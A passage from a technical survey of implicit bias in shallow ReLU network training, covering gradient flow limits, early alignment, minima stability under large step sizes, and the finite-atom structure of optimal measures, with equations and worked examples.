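Vardi and Shamir train the model $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ from $w=0$. They take the slope of the ReLU at zero to be positive so that training can begin. Their data set has the inputs $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$ with labels 16, 18 and 0, where $\gamma\ge0$ can vary. For every $\gamma$, all vectors $(5,-1,s)$ with $s\le0$ fit the data, and the shortest solution has $s=0$.

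Gradient flow reaches $s=0$ only if $\gamma=0$. For $\gamma=1$, $2$ and $5$ it ends at $s\approx-0.04$, $-0.11$ and $-0.21$. The second coordinate of $w$ is positive at first, so the neuron is active on the third input and outputs a positive number there instead of 0. Gradient flow reduces this error partly by making the third coordinate negative. Later the second coordinate falls, the neuron becomes inactive on the third input, and the third coordinate stops changing.

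Suppose that gradient flow always minimised some function $R(w)$ among the solutions. Each of the four limits solves all four data sets, so $R$ must have the same value at all four limits. Rotating or rescaling the data does the same to the limits, so $R(w)=R(w+v)$ for every non-zero $w$ and every $v$ that is perpendicular to $w$ and whose length is a certain fraction of the length of $w$. Since $R$ is also at its minimum at each limit, chains of these equalities imply that $R$ is constant on all non-zero vectors.

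For a network with one hidden neuron, $a\max(0,w\cdot x)$, the same argument shows that $R$ can favour only balanced weights, $|a|=\|w\|$. This version relies on an assumption about the limits of gradient flow. Vardi and Shamir support the assumption with simulations.

The norm is still a good approximate rule for the single neuron. If gradient flow reaches zero loss, its limit is at most twice as far from the start as the nearest solution $w^*$. To see why, consider how the distance to $w^*$ changes during training. Each training point contributes

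$$-\big(\max(0,w\cdot x_i)-\max(0,w^*\cdot x_i)\big)\,(w\cdot x_i-w^*\cdot x_i)$$

to the derivative of half the squared distance, or zero if the neuron is inactive on it. The ReLU never decreases, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and the distance can't grow. The factor of 2 then follows from the triangle inequality. In the counterexample, the limits are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution, so the theorem rules out an exact rule without showing that the norm is a bad guide.

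### Large initial weights

A neuron with $a=w=10$ outputs 100 on the input $x=1$. To raise this output by 1, training only has to change each weight by about 0.05, or half a percent. This is why neurons hardly turn in the kernel regime, the large-weight end of the scaling path that Neumayer and colleagues studied. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

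$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Since the approximation is linear in $\theta$, gradient flow finds the fitting weights closest to $\theta_0$, as in linear regression. In terms of functions, it minimises a kernel norm of the change $f_\theta-f_{\theta_0}$, as Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, note in their review of earlier work. The kernel is

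$$\sum_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)\max(0,w_j\cdot x')\;+\sum_{j\text{ active on }x\text{ and }x'}a_j^2\;x\cdot x',$$

evaluated at the initial weights and known as the neural tangent kernel. The first sum comes from training the output weights and leads to the kernel norm that Bach studied. The second comes from training the input weights.

In the two-point example, the inputs are $x=\pm1$ and both labels are 1. If the network is very wide, its balanced neurons point evenly in all directions, and its initial output is zero, the trained function dips to about 0.77 at $x=0$, whereas the interpolator of least variation norm is the constant 1. If the initial output isn't zero, the trained function also keeps much of that output's arbitrary shape between the training points.

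*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) shows this regime in an experiment with five points on a line and 60 neurons. With large initial weights, the neurons barely moved and the final function was close to the kernel solution. Training reached zero loss much faster than from small weights, but the implicit bias was worse.

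### Small initial weights and early alignment

In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) trained a network of 200 neurons on the inputs $-2,-1,0,1,2$ with labels $1,0,1,0,1$. With larger initial weights, the learned function curved arbitrarily between the points. As they scaled the same initial weights down, it usually approached the straight lines joining neighbouring points. The kinks also moved and gathered in a few places while the loss had hardly changed.

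The explanation is that while all the weights are small, the network outputs almost zero and the residuals are almost equal to the labels. Each neuron then moves as if the others didn't exist. For a balanced neuron with direction $u$ and output weight of sign $s=\pm1$,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=s\,\big(D(u)-(D(u)\cdot u)\,u\big),\qquad \frac{d\log\|w\|}{dt}=s\,D(u)\cdot u,\qquad D(u)=\sum_{i:\,u\cdot x_i>0}y_ix_i .$$

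The vector $D(u)$ depends only on the activation pattern, so it is constant within each activation cone. The first equation describes motion uphill, for $s=1$, or downhill, for $s=-1$, on the function

$$G(u)=D(u)\cdot u=\sum_i y_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i),$$

which is the correlation $g$ from earlier sections with labels in place of residuals. A neuron stops turning if $D(u)=0$ or if $u$ is parallel to $D(u)$. A cone therefore contains at most one stationary direction with $D\neq0$, and many contain none, because the line through $D$ often misses the cone. On a boundary between cones, the same condition applies to the projection of $D$ onto the boundary.

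In early alignment, neurons turn before they grow. This happens because $dw/dt=s\,\|w\|\,D$. Within a cone, $w$ moves only along $D$, so the part of $w$ perpendicular to $D$ keeps its initial size. If the initial scale is $\epsilon$ (the papers use $\lambda$), then by the time the length of $w$ has grown from $\epsilon$ to 1, the angle between $w$ and $D$ has shrunk to about $\epsilon$.

Maennel and colleagues argued, partly heuristically, that as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the trained function approaches one of finitely many functions, which depend on the data but not on the width. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved alignment for small but non-zero $\epsilon$ and almost all data sets for which $G$ has no saddle points. The theorem excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite to their target direction, since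 these can take arbitrarily long to turn. How small $\epsilon$ must be depends on the data but not on the width, so the result also covers infinitely wide networks.

In the two-point example, mass at the diagonals $(\pm1,1)/\sqrt2$ again grows at only 71% of the rate at north. While the mass at north grows from about $\epsilon^2$ to 1, the mass at the diagonals reaches only about $\epsilon^{0.59}$. This is about 0.02 for $\epsilon=0.001$, and it vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. In that limit, training finds the constant function, which is the minimum-norm interpolator.

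### Orthogonal inputs

The two inputs in this example are orthogonal, and Boursier and colleagues prove the same outcome for any number of orthogonal inputs. They train both layers from balanced Gaussian weights of scale $\epsilon$. Let $D_+$ be the sum of $y_ix_i$ over the positive labels and $D_-$ the same sum over the negative labels, and suppose that $\|D_+\|>\|D_-\|$. For inputs of length 1, training has four phases:

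1. Neurons with positive output weights that start active on all the positively labelled points turn towards $D_+$. If they are also active on a negatively labelled point, they turn away from it until they become inactive there. Neurons with negative output weights that start active on all the negatively labelled points turn towards $-D_-$ in the same way.
2. The group along $D_+$ grows first, because its rate of growth is larger. Its total mass $\alpha$ follows approximately $d\alpha/dt=2(\|D_+\|-\alpha)\,\alpha$. It stays tiny until about time $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\|D_+\|$, then quickly rises to $\|D_+\|$, where the network fits the positive labels.
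3. The loss stays almost constant near a saddle point until about time $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\|D_-\|$, when the group along $-D_-$ grows and fits the negative labels.
4. The remaining error shrinks exponentially.

The result is equivalent to a network with two neurons, the same one that Ergen and Pilanci found by using the convex program for orthogonal inputs. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the weights approach those of an interpolating network with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, and therefore the smallest variation norm.

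Orthogonality simplifies the proof because a neuron that has become inactive on a point stays inactive on it, and because neurons keep their direction while they grow. In the experiment with five points on a line, where the inputs can't all be orthogonal, neurons turned as they grew, but the final function still had few kinks.

One of their experiments used the inputs $x=-0.5$ and $x=2$ with labels $-1$ and $1$, which are orthogonal once we append the constant 1. The growth rates differ by a factor of two, and the loss began to fall after about 5,000 steps and again after about 11,000. The minimum-norm interpolator here is

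$$f(x)=\max(0,\,0.4x+0.2)-\max(0,\,0.8-0.4x).$$

The function follows a straight line between the two points and is half as steep outside them. Its variation norm is 1.34, compared with about 1.99 for the straight line through both points. Training produced a function with two kinks, although some researchers had conjectured that it would produce a linear function whenever one fits the data.

### Three points that alignment can't fit

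Alignment can also remove neurons that are needed later. Maennel and colleagues had already noticed one such case, where all the inputs lie in the unit ball before we append the constant and all the labels are positive. Then $G$ has only one maximum, at a direction that is active on every point. In the limit of infinitely small initial weights, the network behaves like a single neuron, which usually can't fit the labels. They expected small but non-zero initial weights to avoid this, because some neurons would still point elsewhere after the initial phase.

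Boursier and Flammarion show that this isn't always true. One of the data sets covered by their theorem has inputs $-0.9$, $0$ and $0.9$ with labels $1$, $0.1$ and $1$. Two neurons can fit it:

$$\max(0,\,1.056x+0.05)+\max(0,\,0.05-1.056x).$$

But for every $\epsilon$ below a fixed threshold, and for every width, gradient flow converges to a network that matches the least-squares line on the training points. For these data the line is the constant 0.7, which leaves a squared loss of 0.27.

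At the start, every positive neuron that is active on at least one point turns north. These neurons grow together and behave like one linear function on the data, so they settle at the least-squares fit, with residuals $0.3$, $-0.6$ and $0.3$. The correlation

$$g(u)=0.3\max(0,u\cdot x_1)-0.6\max(0,u\cdot x_2)+0.3\max(0,u\cdot x_3)$$

is never negative, so no neuron with a negative output weight can lower the loss. A positive neuron pointing east could, since $g$ is 0.27 there. By then, however, the only positive neurons outside a narrow cone around north are inactive on all three points, and those never move.

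This doesn't contradict Chizat and Bach's 2018 theorem, which assumes enough smoothness to prevent the flow from tearing the initial surface of neurons. The ReLU's kink allows such a tear. A neuron that is only just active on a single data point turns north at a finite speed, while its neighbour across the kink stays still, so a gap opens between them. Wojtowytsch's theorem covers the ReLU but avoids the problem by assuming infinitely many data points.

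The failure on these three points depends on the initial weights. The theorem assumes that $|a_j|\ge\|w_j\|$ at initialisation for every neuron, so no output weight changes sign. Without this assumption, some output weights change sign during alignment, the neurons still cover all directions, and training fits the three points. On a larger data set, training failed even without the assumption. Boursier and Flammarion also report a network that ended up equivalent to five neurons on data that need eight.

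They argue that such a solution fits the training data poorly but may still predict well on new data. The constant 0.7 is the best fit a single neuron can achieve here, and if the label 0.1 were mostly noise, this constant could predict better than the exact fit. In later work they confirmed this for data from a noisy linear model.

### Random inputs in high dimension

Random inputs with many coordinates are nearly orthogonal, so they lie between the cases above. Lai and colleagues study networks of one or two neurons on such inputs, with the output weights fixed at $1$ or $-1$. They assume the dimension is larger than a constant times $n^2$ if all the coordinates have the same variance, and they allow any labels of similar size. Because the output weights are fixed, the relevant norm is the Euclidean norm of the input weights instead of the variation norm.

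A single positive neuron can fit the positive labels, but the best it can do for the negative ones is to output zero. The shortest weight vector that achieves this solves

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x_i=y_i\ \text{ if } y_i>0,\qquad w\cdot x_i\le0\ \text{ if } y_i<0 .$$

At the solution, some of the inequalities hold with equality and the rest have no effect. The solution is therefore the same as that of linear regression on all the points with positive labels and a subset of the other points, with the labels in that subset changed to 0. No formula is known for this subset.

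Gradient descent selects a different subset. Lai and colleagues start from small weights that make the neuron active on every training point. After one step, the neuron is inactive on all the negatively labelled points but still active on all the positively labelled ones. This pattern doesn't change afterwards, so the rest of training is ordinary linear regression on the positively labelled points alone.

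The two solutions differ because of the length of that first step. Take the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with labels $1$ and $-1$, and a step size of 0.5. From near zero, the first step moves the weights to about $(0.5,-0.5)$. The neuron is now inactive on the second input, so its second weight stops changing while its first converges to 1. The limit is about $(1,-0.5)$, whereas the shortest solution is $(1,0)$. Under gradient flow, the second weight would have stopped at 0, where the neuron first becomes inactive on the second input.

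Let $n_+$ and $n_-$ be the numbers of positive and negative labels, and $T$ the average squared length of an input. Lai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance between the two solutions is of order $\sqrt{n_-/T}$ for labels of order 1. The shortest solution has a length of order $\sqrt{n_+/T}$. If there are as many negative labels as positive ones, the distance is therefore a constant fraction of that length, however high the dimension, although Lai and colleagues describe the solutions as very close in high dimensions.

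With one positive and one negative neuron, each neuron learns the labels of its own sign and the network fits all the data. The positive neuron's distance from the minimum-norm solution is of order $\sqrt{n_-/T}$ and the negative neuron's is of order $\sqrt{n_+/T}$, so at least one of them never reaches that solution. For more than two neurons, Lai and colleagues have results only if different neurons are active on different points at initialisation.

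The assumption that each neuron starts active on all the points also matters. In their simulations with random initial weights, a single neuron that started inactive on a positively labelled point stayed inactive there, and training ended in a poor local minimum. They cite a 2025 result by Dana, Bach and Pillaud-Vivien that networks with enough randomly initialised neurons reach zero loss on such data, but that result doesn't determine which interpolating network training reaches.

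### What the minimum-norm result requires

The theorem for orthogonal inputs remains the clearest case in which regression without weight decay gives the interpolator of least variation norm. It assumes infinitely small steps and a very small initial scale. It also assumes that, at the start, at least one positive neuron is active on every positively labelled point and at least one negative neuron is active on every negatively labelled point.

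With random initial weights, the last condition requires enormous networks. A given neuron has a positive output weight and is active on each of $n_+$ orthogonal points with probability $2^{-(n_++1)}$, which is about one in two million for 20 points. Without such a neuron, it takes several neurons to fit the positive labels, and the norm is larger.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) examines how much the norm reached by gradient flow exceeds the minimum. It cites a proof that with fewer than about $2^n$ neurons, gradient flow most likely does not reach the minimum norm, however small the initial weights. But it proves that, with high probability, the squared norm of the weights is still of order $\sqrt n$, the same order as the minimum. A network with a separate neuron for each point would have a squared norm of order $n$. The norm also decreases as the network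 gets wider, so realistic widths give an approximate version of the result.

The required initial scale is of order $e^{-cn}/\sqrt m$ for some constant $c$. In experiments by Boursier and colleagues, much larger initial weights also seemed to lead to the minimum norm, without the plateau between the two groups. Outside the orthogonal case, reducing the scale doesn't always help, since the three-point failure occurs at every scale below its threshold. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise between a useful bias and reaching zero loss, but such scales are even harder to analyse.

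The proof requires inner products between inputs to be no larger than about $\epsilon$. Ordinary random data don't satisfy this. Boursier and colleagues trained 200 neurons on 75 random inputs in 150 dimensions, with labels from a six-neuron network and an initial scale of about $10^{-20}$. The loss went to zero and training passed through similar phases, but the final network wasn't equivalent to two neurons. Two directions accounted for about 80% of the variation in its input weights.

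For regression with several inputs, Liang and colleagues list only three settings in which earlier work had followed training, without added noise, to a network with few distinct neurons: orthogonal inputs, labels generated by a single neuron, and the three-point example. In the three-point example, the network doesn't fit the data, so it isn't an interpolator of any norm.

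## How the step size limits the solutions gradient descent can keep (from 2021)

Until about 2021, most proofs about implicit bias assumed gradient flow or very small steps. Their results depended on the initial weights and couldn't explain why changing the step size often changes the trained function. In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021) studied which minima gradient descent can stay at. For networks with one real input, they proved that larger steps rule out functions whose slope changes a lot, whatever the initial weights.

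### The largest curvature that gradient descent tolerates

Suppose the loss is $\frac h2\theta^2$, with a single weight $\theta$ and curvature $h$. A gradient descent step of size $s$ (the papers write $\eta$) gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-s\,h\,\theta_t=(1-sh)\,\theta_t .$$

The distance from the minimum doesn't grow if $|1-sh|\le1$, which means $h\le 2/s$. For $s=0.1$, $h$ can be at most 20. If $h=15$, each step jumps across the minimum and halves the distance to it. If $h=21$, each step multiplies the distance by 1.1, so gradient descent started 0.001 from the minimum is almost 14 away after 100 steps.

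With many weights, the loss near a minimum is approximately quadratic, so the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima where the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is at most $2/s$. The same condition applies to stochastic gradient descent, because its average step is a gradient descent step.

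Sharpness depends on how a neuron's amount is split between its input and output weights. For one neuron without a bias and the training point $x=1$ with label 1, the loss is $\frac12(aw-1)^2$. Every minimum has $aw=1$ and sharpness $a^2+w^2$. The sharpness is 2 at $(a,w)=(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so with step size $s=0.1$ gradient descent can stay at the first minimum but not at the second. *Product-Stability* (2026) notes that losses that depend on a product of two weights can have arbitrarily sharp minima. Gradient descent moves away from minima that are too sharp for its step size, however close it starts.

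Finite steps also make the neuron more balanced. With $r=aw-1$, each step multiplies $a^2-w^2$ by $1-s^2r^2$, whereas gradient flow leaves this difference unchanged. Small oscillations around a minimum that is too sharp therefore move the weights towards flatter, more balanced minima.

In experiments with real networks, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches about $2/s$ and then hovers there. They called this the edge of stability. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises an explanation by Damian and colleagues, in which the weights begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction once the sharpness exceeds $2/s$, and the oscillations push them towards regions of lower sharpness.

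### From curvature to kinks

The papers in this section average the squared loss over the data, so the loss is $L=\frac1{2n}\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. The network of Mulayoff and colleagues is $f(x)=\sum_ja_j\max(0,w_jx+b_j)+c$. If it interpolates the data, the residuals vanish and the Hessian is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient, because the average of squares is at least the square of the average. The constant $c$ contributes 1 to this squared length. Now consider a neuron that is active on a fraction $P$ of the training points. Let $M$ be the mean of those points and $D$ their mean distance from the neuron's kink. The averages of its derivatives with respect to $w$, $b$ and $a$ have absolute values $|a|P|M|$, $|a|P$ and $P|w|D$, so it contributes

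$$a^2P^2(1+M^2)+P^2w^2D^2\;\ge\;2\,|aw|\,P^2D\sqrt{1+M^2}.$$

The same inequality between squares and products turned weight decay into a penalty on mass. Here $|aw|$ is the change of slope at the kink. Adding up the neurons and requiring a sharpness of at most $2/s$ gives the theorem of Mulayoff and colleagues:

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1s-\frac12,\qquad g(x)=\min\{g_-(x),\,g_+(x)\},$$

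$$g_+(x)=\mathbb P(X>x)^2\;\mathbb E[X-x\mid X>x]\,\sqrt{1+\mathbb E[X\mid X>x]^2},$$

$$g_-(x)=\mathbb P(X<x)^2\;\mathbb E[x-X\mid X<x]\,\sqrt{1+\mathbb E[X\mid X<x]^2}.$$

Here $X$ is a randomly chosen training input. The weight $g$ is a minimum because a kink in $f$ could come from a neuron that is active on one side of it or the other. The bound therefore holds for every network that represents $f$, provided no kink lies exactly on a training point.

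The weight $g$ fades near the edge of the data because a neuron with its kink there can be active on only a few points, and only weakly. Changing the neuron's weights hardly changes the loss, so even a large change of slope adds little curvature. For many inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, $g$ is about 0.14 at $x=0$, 0.02 at $x=0.5$ and 0.00017 at $x=0.9$. Beyond the outermost training points $g$ is zero, so the step size doesn't limit the function there.

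To test this, Mulayoff and colleagues trained 80 neurons on ten points with 200 different step sizes, always from the same initial weights. The final sharpness was close to $2/s$, and larger steps gave functions that bent less, especially in the middle of the data. The effect depended on the scale of the initial weights. From moderate initial weights, all step sizes below some threshold led to the same minimum, which was flat enough to be stable at all of those step sizes.

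### A limit on the norm

Weight decay favours the interpolator with the smallest norm. The stability condition excludes only functions whose weighted norm is too large, and the initial weights and the training path determine which of the remaining functions gradient descent reaches.

For the four points used earlier, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$, the interpolator with a single kink at $x=1.5$ changes slope by 2 there. Since $g(1.5)$ is about 0.28, its weighted norm is about 0.56, and gradient descent can't keep it if $s$ is larger than about 0.94. With $s=0.1$, however, the limit on the weighted norm is 9.5, about 17 times this function's value. Many much more irregular interpolators also meet this limit.

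Even minimising the weighted norm wouldn't favour functions with few kinks. As $x$ moves between two neighbouring training points, the sets of points to its left and right stay the same, so $g_+$ and $g_-$ are straight lines in each gap and their minimum $g$ is concave. Splitting a kink into two within the gap, without changing the function outside it, can therefore lower the weighted norm but never raise it. In the example, two kinks close to $x=1$ and $x=2$ reduce it from 0.56 to about 0.48. Penalising the biases has the opposite effect because the resulting weight, $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, is convex.

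The functions that remain at very large step sizes thus tend to have kinks on the training points, a case the theorem excludes. Mulayoff and colleagues prove a second version that covers this case, but its bound has an extra term that is small only if the network has few surplus neurons compared with the number of training points.

### Noisy labels with one input

The first theorem also assumes that the network interpolates the data. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that this assumption contradicts stability when the labels are noisy. Suppose the inputs are $n$ equally spaced points and the labels are pure noise of size $\sigma$. The slope of any interpolating function must change by about $\sigma n$ at a typical point, so its weighted norm is of order $\sigma n^2$. For fixed $\sigma$, gradient descent can't keep such a function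 unless the step size is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, however wide the network is.

Without interpolation, the Hessian has a second term, which contains the residuals. Qiao and colleagues bound it by the training loss and obtain

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1s-\frac12+x_{\max}\sqrt{2L},$$

where $x_{\max}\ge1$ bounds the absolute values of the inputs. In the interior of the data, where $g$ stays above a positive constant, this limits the total variation of the slope. With bounded labels and predictions, the gap between training and test error there shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/5}$, up to logarithms. This is the sense in which stable minima can't overfit.

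If the network also fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, its mean squared distance from the true function is at most of order

$$n^{-4/5},$$

again up to logarithms and in the interior. Halving this bound takes about 2.4 times as much data. No method can do better in the worst case for targets whose slope has bounded total variation, and kernel methods can't match it. For evenly distributed inputs, the interior can be the middle two thirds of the interval.

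The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches a stable solution with such a low training loss, although it did in the experiments for a wide range of step sizes. Larger steps also gave functions with fewer kinks, which the inequality alone doesn't explain. If the step size is too large, the true function exceeds the limit, so the error first falls and then rises as $s$ increases.

These guarantees rely on the squared loss, whose second derivative is the same for every prediction. With the logistic loss, the second derivative shrinks like $e^{-\gamma}$ when the margin $\gamma$ is large. Qiao and Wang (2025) use this in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* to construct, for equally spaced inputs and any labels, a network with margin $\gamma$ at every point and sharpness of at most order $(n^2\gamma+1)e^{-\gamma}$. Arbitrarily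 flat networks can therefore fit pure noise. They recover a near-optimal error rate only between the outermost regions where the predictions remain uncertain, and only if the excess error is already shrinking as the amount of data grows. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that gradient descent can converge in classification even when the sharpness exceeds $2/s$.

### Several inputs

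Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extend the bound for interpolating networks to $p$ real inputs. Write each neuron as $a_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x-t_j)$ with $\|u_j\|=1$. Then

$$\sum_j|a_j|\,g(u_j,t_j)\le\frac1s-\frac12,$$

where $g(u,t)$ is the smaller of $\tilde g(u,t)$ and $\tilde g(-u,-t)$, and

$$\tilde g(u,t)=\mathbb P(u\cdot X>t)^2\;\mathbb E[u\cdot X-t\mid u\cdot X>t]\,\sqrt{1+\big\|\mathbb E[X\mid u\cdot X>t]\big\|^2}.$$

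In terms of the measure, the left side is $\int g\,d|\mu|$, a weighted total-variation norm. Its smallest value over all measures that represent a given function is that function's weighted variation norm. Setting $g=1$ gives the norm that Ongie and colleagues derived with the Radon transform.

In two or more input dimensions, if the pyramid $\max(0,\,1-\sum_k|x_k|)$ lies inside the region that the training inputs surround, its weighted norm is infinite, like its unweighted norm. For any fixed step size, stable two-layer networks can't approximate this pyramid arbitrarily well. A network with two hidden layers represents it exactly, and in an experiment gradient descent with a fixed step size converged to that network.

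Nacson and colleagues also show that a function is stable if its unweighted norm, a second weighted norm and its smallest slope are small enough compared with $1/s$. Functions that weight decay favours can therefore be stable, but a stable function may have a very large unweighted norm.

When 200 neurons were trained to distinguish zeros from ones in 512 MNIST images, larger steps gave better accuracy on new images. In another experiment, with random labels on 100 Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the biases grew with the step size. This growth is expected because a neuron can lower the weighted norm without reducing its mass, by moving its hyperplane towards the edge of the data.

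### Neurons that are active on very few points

With one input, the data have only two ends. A ball in many dimensions has far more room near its edge, and Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that this can ruin generalisation. They draw inputs uniformly from the unit ball in $p$ dimensions, for which the weight near the edge behaves like $(1-|t|)^{p+2}$. Their hard example, without constants that depend on $p$, works as follows:

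1. Cut a thin cap of height $\varepsilon$ off the ball with a hyperplane, and place a neuron there that is active only on the cap. To reach height 1 at the edge, it needs an output weight of $1/\varepsilon$. Its weighted norm is only $\varepsilon^{p+2}/\varepsilon=\varepsilon^{p+1}$.
2. About $\varepsilon^{-(p-1)/2}$ such caps fit on the ball without overlapping. Each takes up a fraction $\varepsilon^{(p+1)/2}$ of the volume, so with $\varepsilon=n^{-2/(p+1)}$ a cap contains about one training point.
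3. Use neurons on any selection of the caps. Together they have a weighted norm of at most order $\varepsilon^{(p+3)/2}$, which is less than $1/n$. Their unweighted mass can be of order $n$.

With about one noisy label per cap, no method can reliably tell which caps have a neuron. The caps cover a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the ball, so the mean squared error is at least of order

$$n^{-2/(p+1)}.$$

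Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove this lower bound for every estimation method on the class of functions with bounded weighted norm, for $p>1$. They also prove it for the gap between training and test error of stable solutions. The gap still vanishes as the data grow, but their upper bound on it shrinks only like $n^{-1/(2p+2)}$. For networks with small unweighted norm, the gap shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension. With 20 inputs, halving the gap takes 16 times as much data at this rate and about 1,400 times as much at the rate of the lower bound.

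The lower bound concerns the worst functions in the class. Gradient descent might avoid these, but in experiments it found similar ones. The researchers trained 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy samples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With $s=0.9$ and no weight decay, the sharpness hovered around $2/s$, and most neurons kept large weights but were active on at most about 10% of the data. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. With weight decay and $s=0.01$, the error was 0.055. The two runs differed in step size as well as weight decay, and a linear target suits weight decay because its variation norm is small.

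On a sphere, the stability condition can allow a network to memorise everything. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, use the fact that a hyperplane can separate any point of a sphere from finitely many others. Each training point can then have its own neuron, active on that point alone. Give the neuron output weight $\pm1$ and scale its input weights and bias so that it outputs $y_i$. At $x_i$, the derivatives with respect to its input weights, bias and output weight have squared lengths $1$, $1$ and $y_i^2$. Without the constant $c$, the sharpness of the whole network is therefore at most

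$$\frac{y_{\max}^2+2}{n},$$

where $y_{\max}$ is the largest absolute label. The input weights may have to be enormous, but their length doesn't appear in this bound. With $c$ the bound increases by 1, so almost any step size below 2 still allows the network to fit arbitrary labels. If the neurons have no biases, their hyperplanes pass through the centre and can't isolate single points. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, the gap then shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/4}$.

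Low-dimensional data make it harder to isolate points. If the inputs come from a mixture of uniform distributions on $k$-dimensional balls, the gap is at most of order $n^{-1/(2k+4)}$, and the exponent doesn't depend on $p$. In 50 dimensions, with noise of variance 1, networks trained on a union of 20 lines had an error of 0.07, compared with 1.02 on a sphere. Real images are only approximately low-dimensional, but the researchers saw a similar effect on MNIST. With 30,000 training points and the same target function, networks quickly fitted the noise on Gaussian inputs, but on the images they resisted fitting it for tens of thousands of steps.

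### What convolution changes

Images are often normalised to lie close to a sphere, yet convolutional networks generalise well on them. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a two-layer network in which each neuron applies the same weights to all $J$ small patches of the input, each with $k$ coordinates, and averages the results. The stability condition again limits a weighted norm, but the weight now depends on how many patches activate a neuron instead of how many whole inputs do.

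For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, a patch contains only a small part of each unit vector. Its squared length is about $k/p$ on average, so with $k=9$ and $p=1000$ a typical patch has length about 0.09. The patches therefore lie near the origin, where a hyperplane can't easily separate one from the rest. Liang, Singh and colleagues prove that for fixed $k$ and large $p$, the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/6}$, though the constants in this bound may depend on the dimension.

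Small patches aren't enough by themselves. For example, inserting two zeros after each coordinate of points on a sphere in three dimensions gives inputs with nine coordinates. Patches of three consecutive coordinates have the form $(z,0,0)$ and lie on a line. But a patch made of every third coordinate can contain the whole original point, so such patches lie on a sphere again and the same problem arises. More generally, if no patch has norm above 1 and every training input with a non-zero label has a patch of norm 1 that occurs nowhere else in the data, then a network with at most $n$ neurons can fit all the labels with a sharpness barely above 1.

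Patches of natural images are much more alike. For $3\times3$ colour patches from CIFAR-10, which have 27 coordinates, three directions account for 90% of the variance, whereas for whole images it takes more than 100. The researchers then trained a convolutional and a fully connected network of the same width on CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels and $s=0.2$. Both reached a sharpness of about 10, which is $2/s$. The fully connected network fitted the noise, while the convolutional network's training loss stopped falling near the noise level.

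## Why every optimal measure is a finite network (2020 to 2026)

Before 2020, theory guaranteed that some optimal measure consists of at most $n$ atoms. It didn't rule out other optimal measures with mass spread along an arc, and a training algorithm that reaches the minimum could end at any of them. In *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, de Dios and Bruna (2020) proved that every optimal measure consists of finitely many atoms.

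### Merging mass lowers the cost

The convex program of Pilanci and Ergen relies on merging neurons of the same sign within an activation cone, which never increases the total mass. The proof by de Dios and Bruna uses the fact that merging strictly decreases the total mass unless the neurons already have the same direction. For example, two neurons of mass $\frac12$ at an angle $\gamma$ merge into one neuron of mass $\cos(\gamma/2)$, so at 60 degrees the total mass falls from 1 to 0.87. Mass spread over part of a cone similarly merges into the vector $\int u\,d\mu(u)$, whose length is less than the total mass unless all the mass sits at one point.

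An optimal measure can't have positive mass at two different directions in the same cone, and the same holds for negative mass. Since there are finitely many cones, the measure has finitely many atoms. The argument covers weight decay as well as exact interpolation, because a minimiser of the penalised problem must have the least total mass among all measures with the same predictions.

The paper's claim that each cone contains at most one atom is slightly too strong. The proof assumes we can always transfer mass between neurons of opposite sign. This assumption fails for the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with labels $1$ and $-1$, where the optimal network has atoms of opposite sign on the two edges of the first quadrant and their difference lies outside the quadrant.

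The transfer does work if one of the atoms lies strictly inside the cone, because subtracting a small multiple of the other vector from it keeps it inside and lowers the total mass. A cone and its boundary therefore contain either a single atom in the interior or at most two atoms of opposite sign on the boundary.

The directions in every minimiser also come from one shared list. If two minimisers had positive mass at different directions of the same cone, their average would be a minimiser with positive mass at both, which is impossible. Minimisers can therefore differ only in the mass at each direction. If we knew the list, finding the masses would be a linear program with one variable for each direction. But we don't know the list in advance, and its length can grow exponentially with the input dimension, so the theorem doesn't make training easier.

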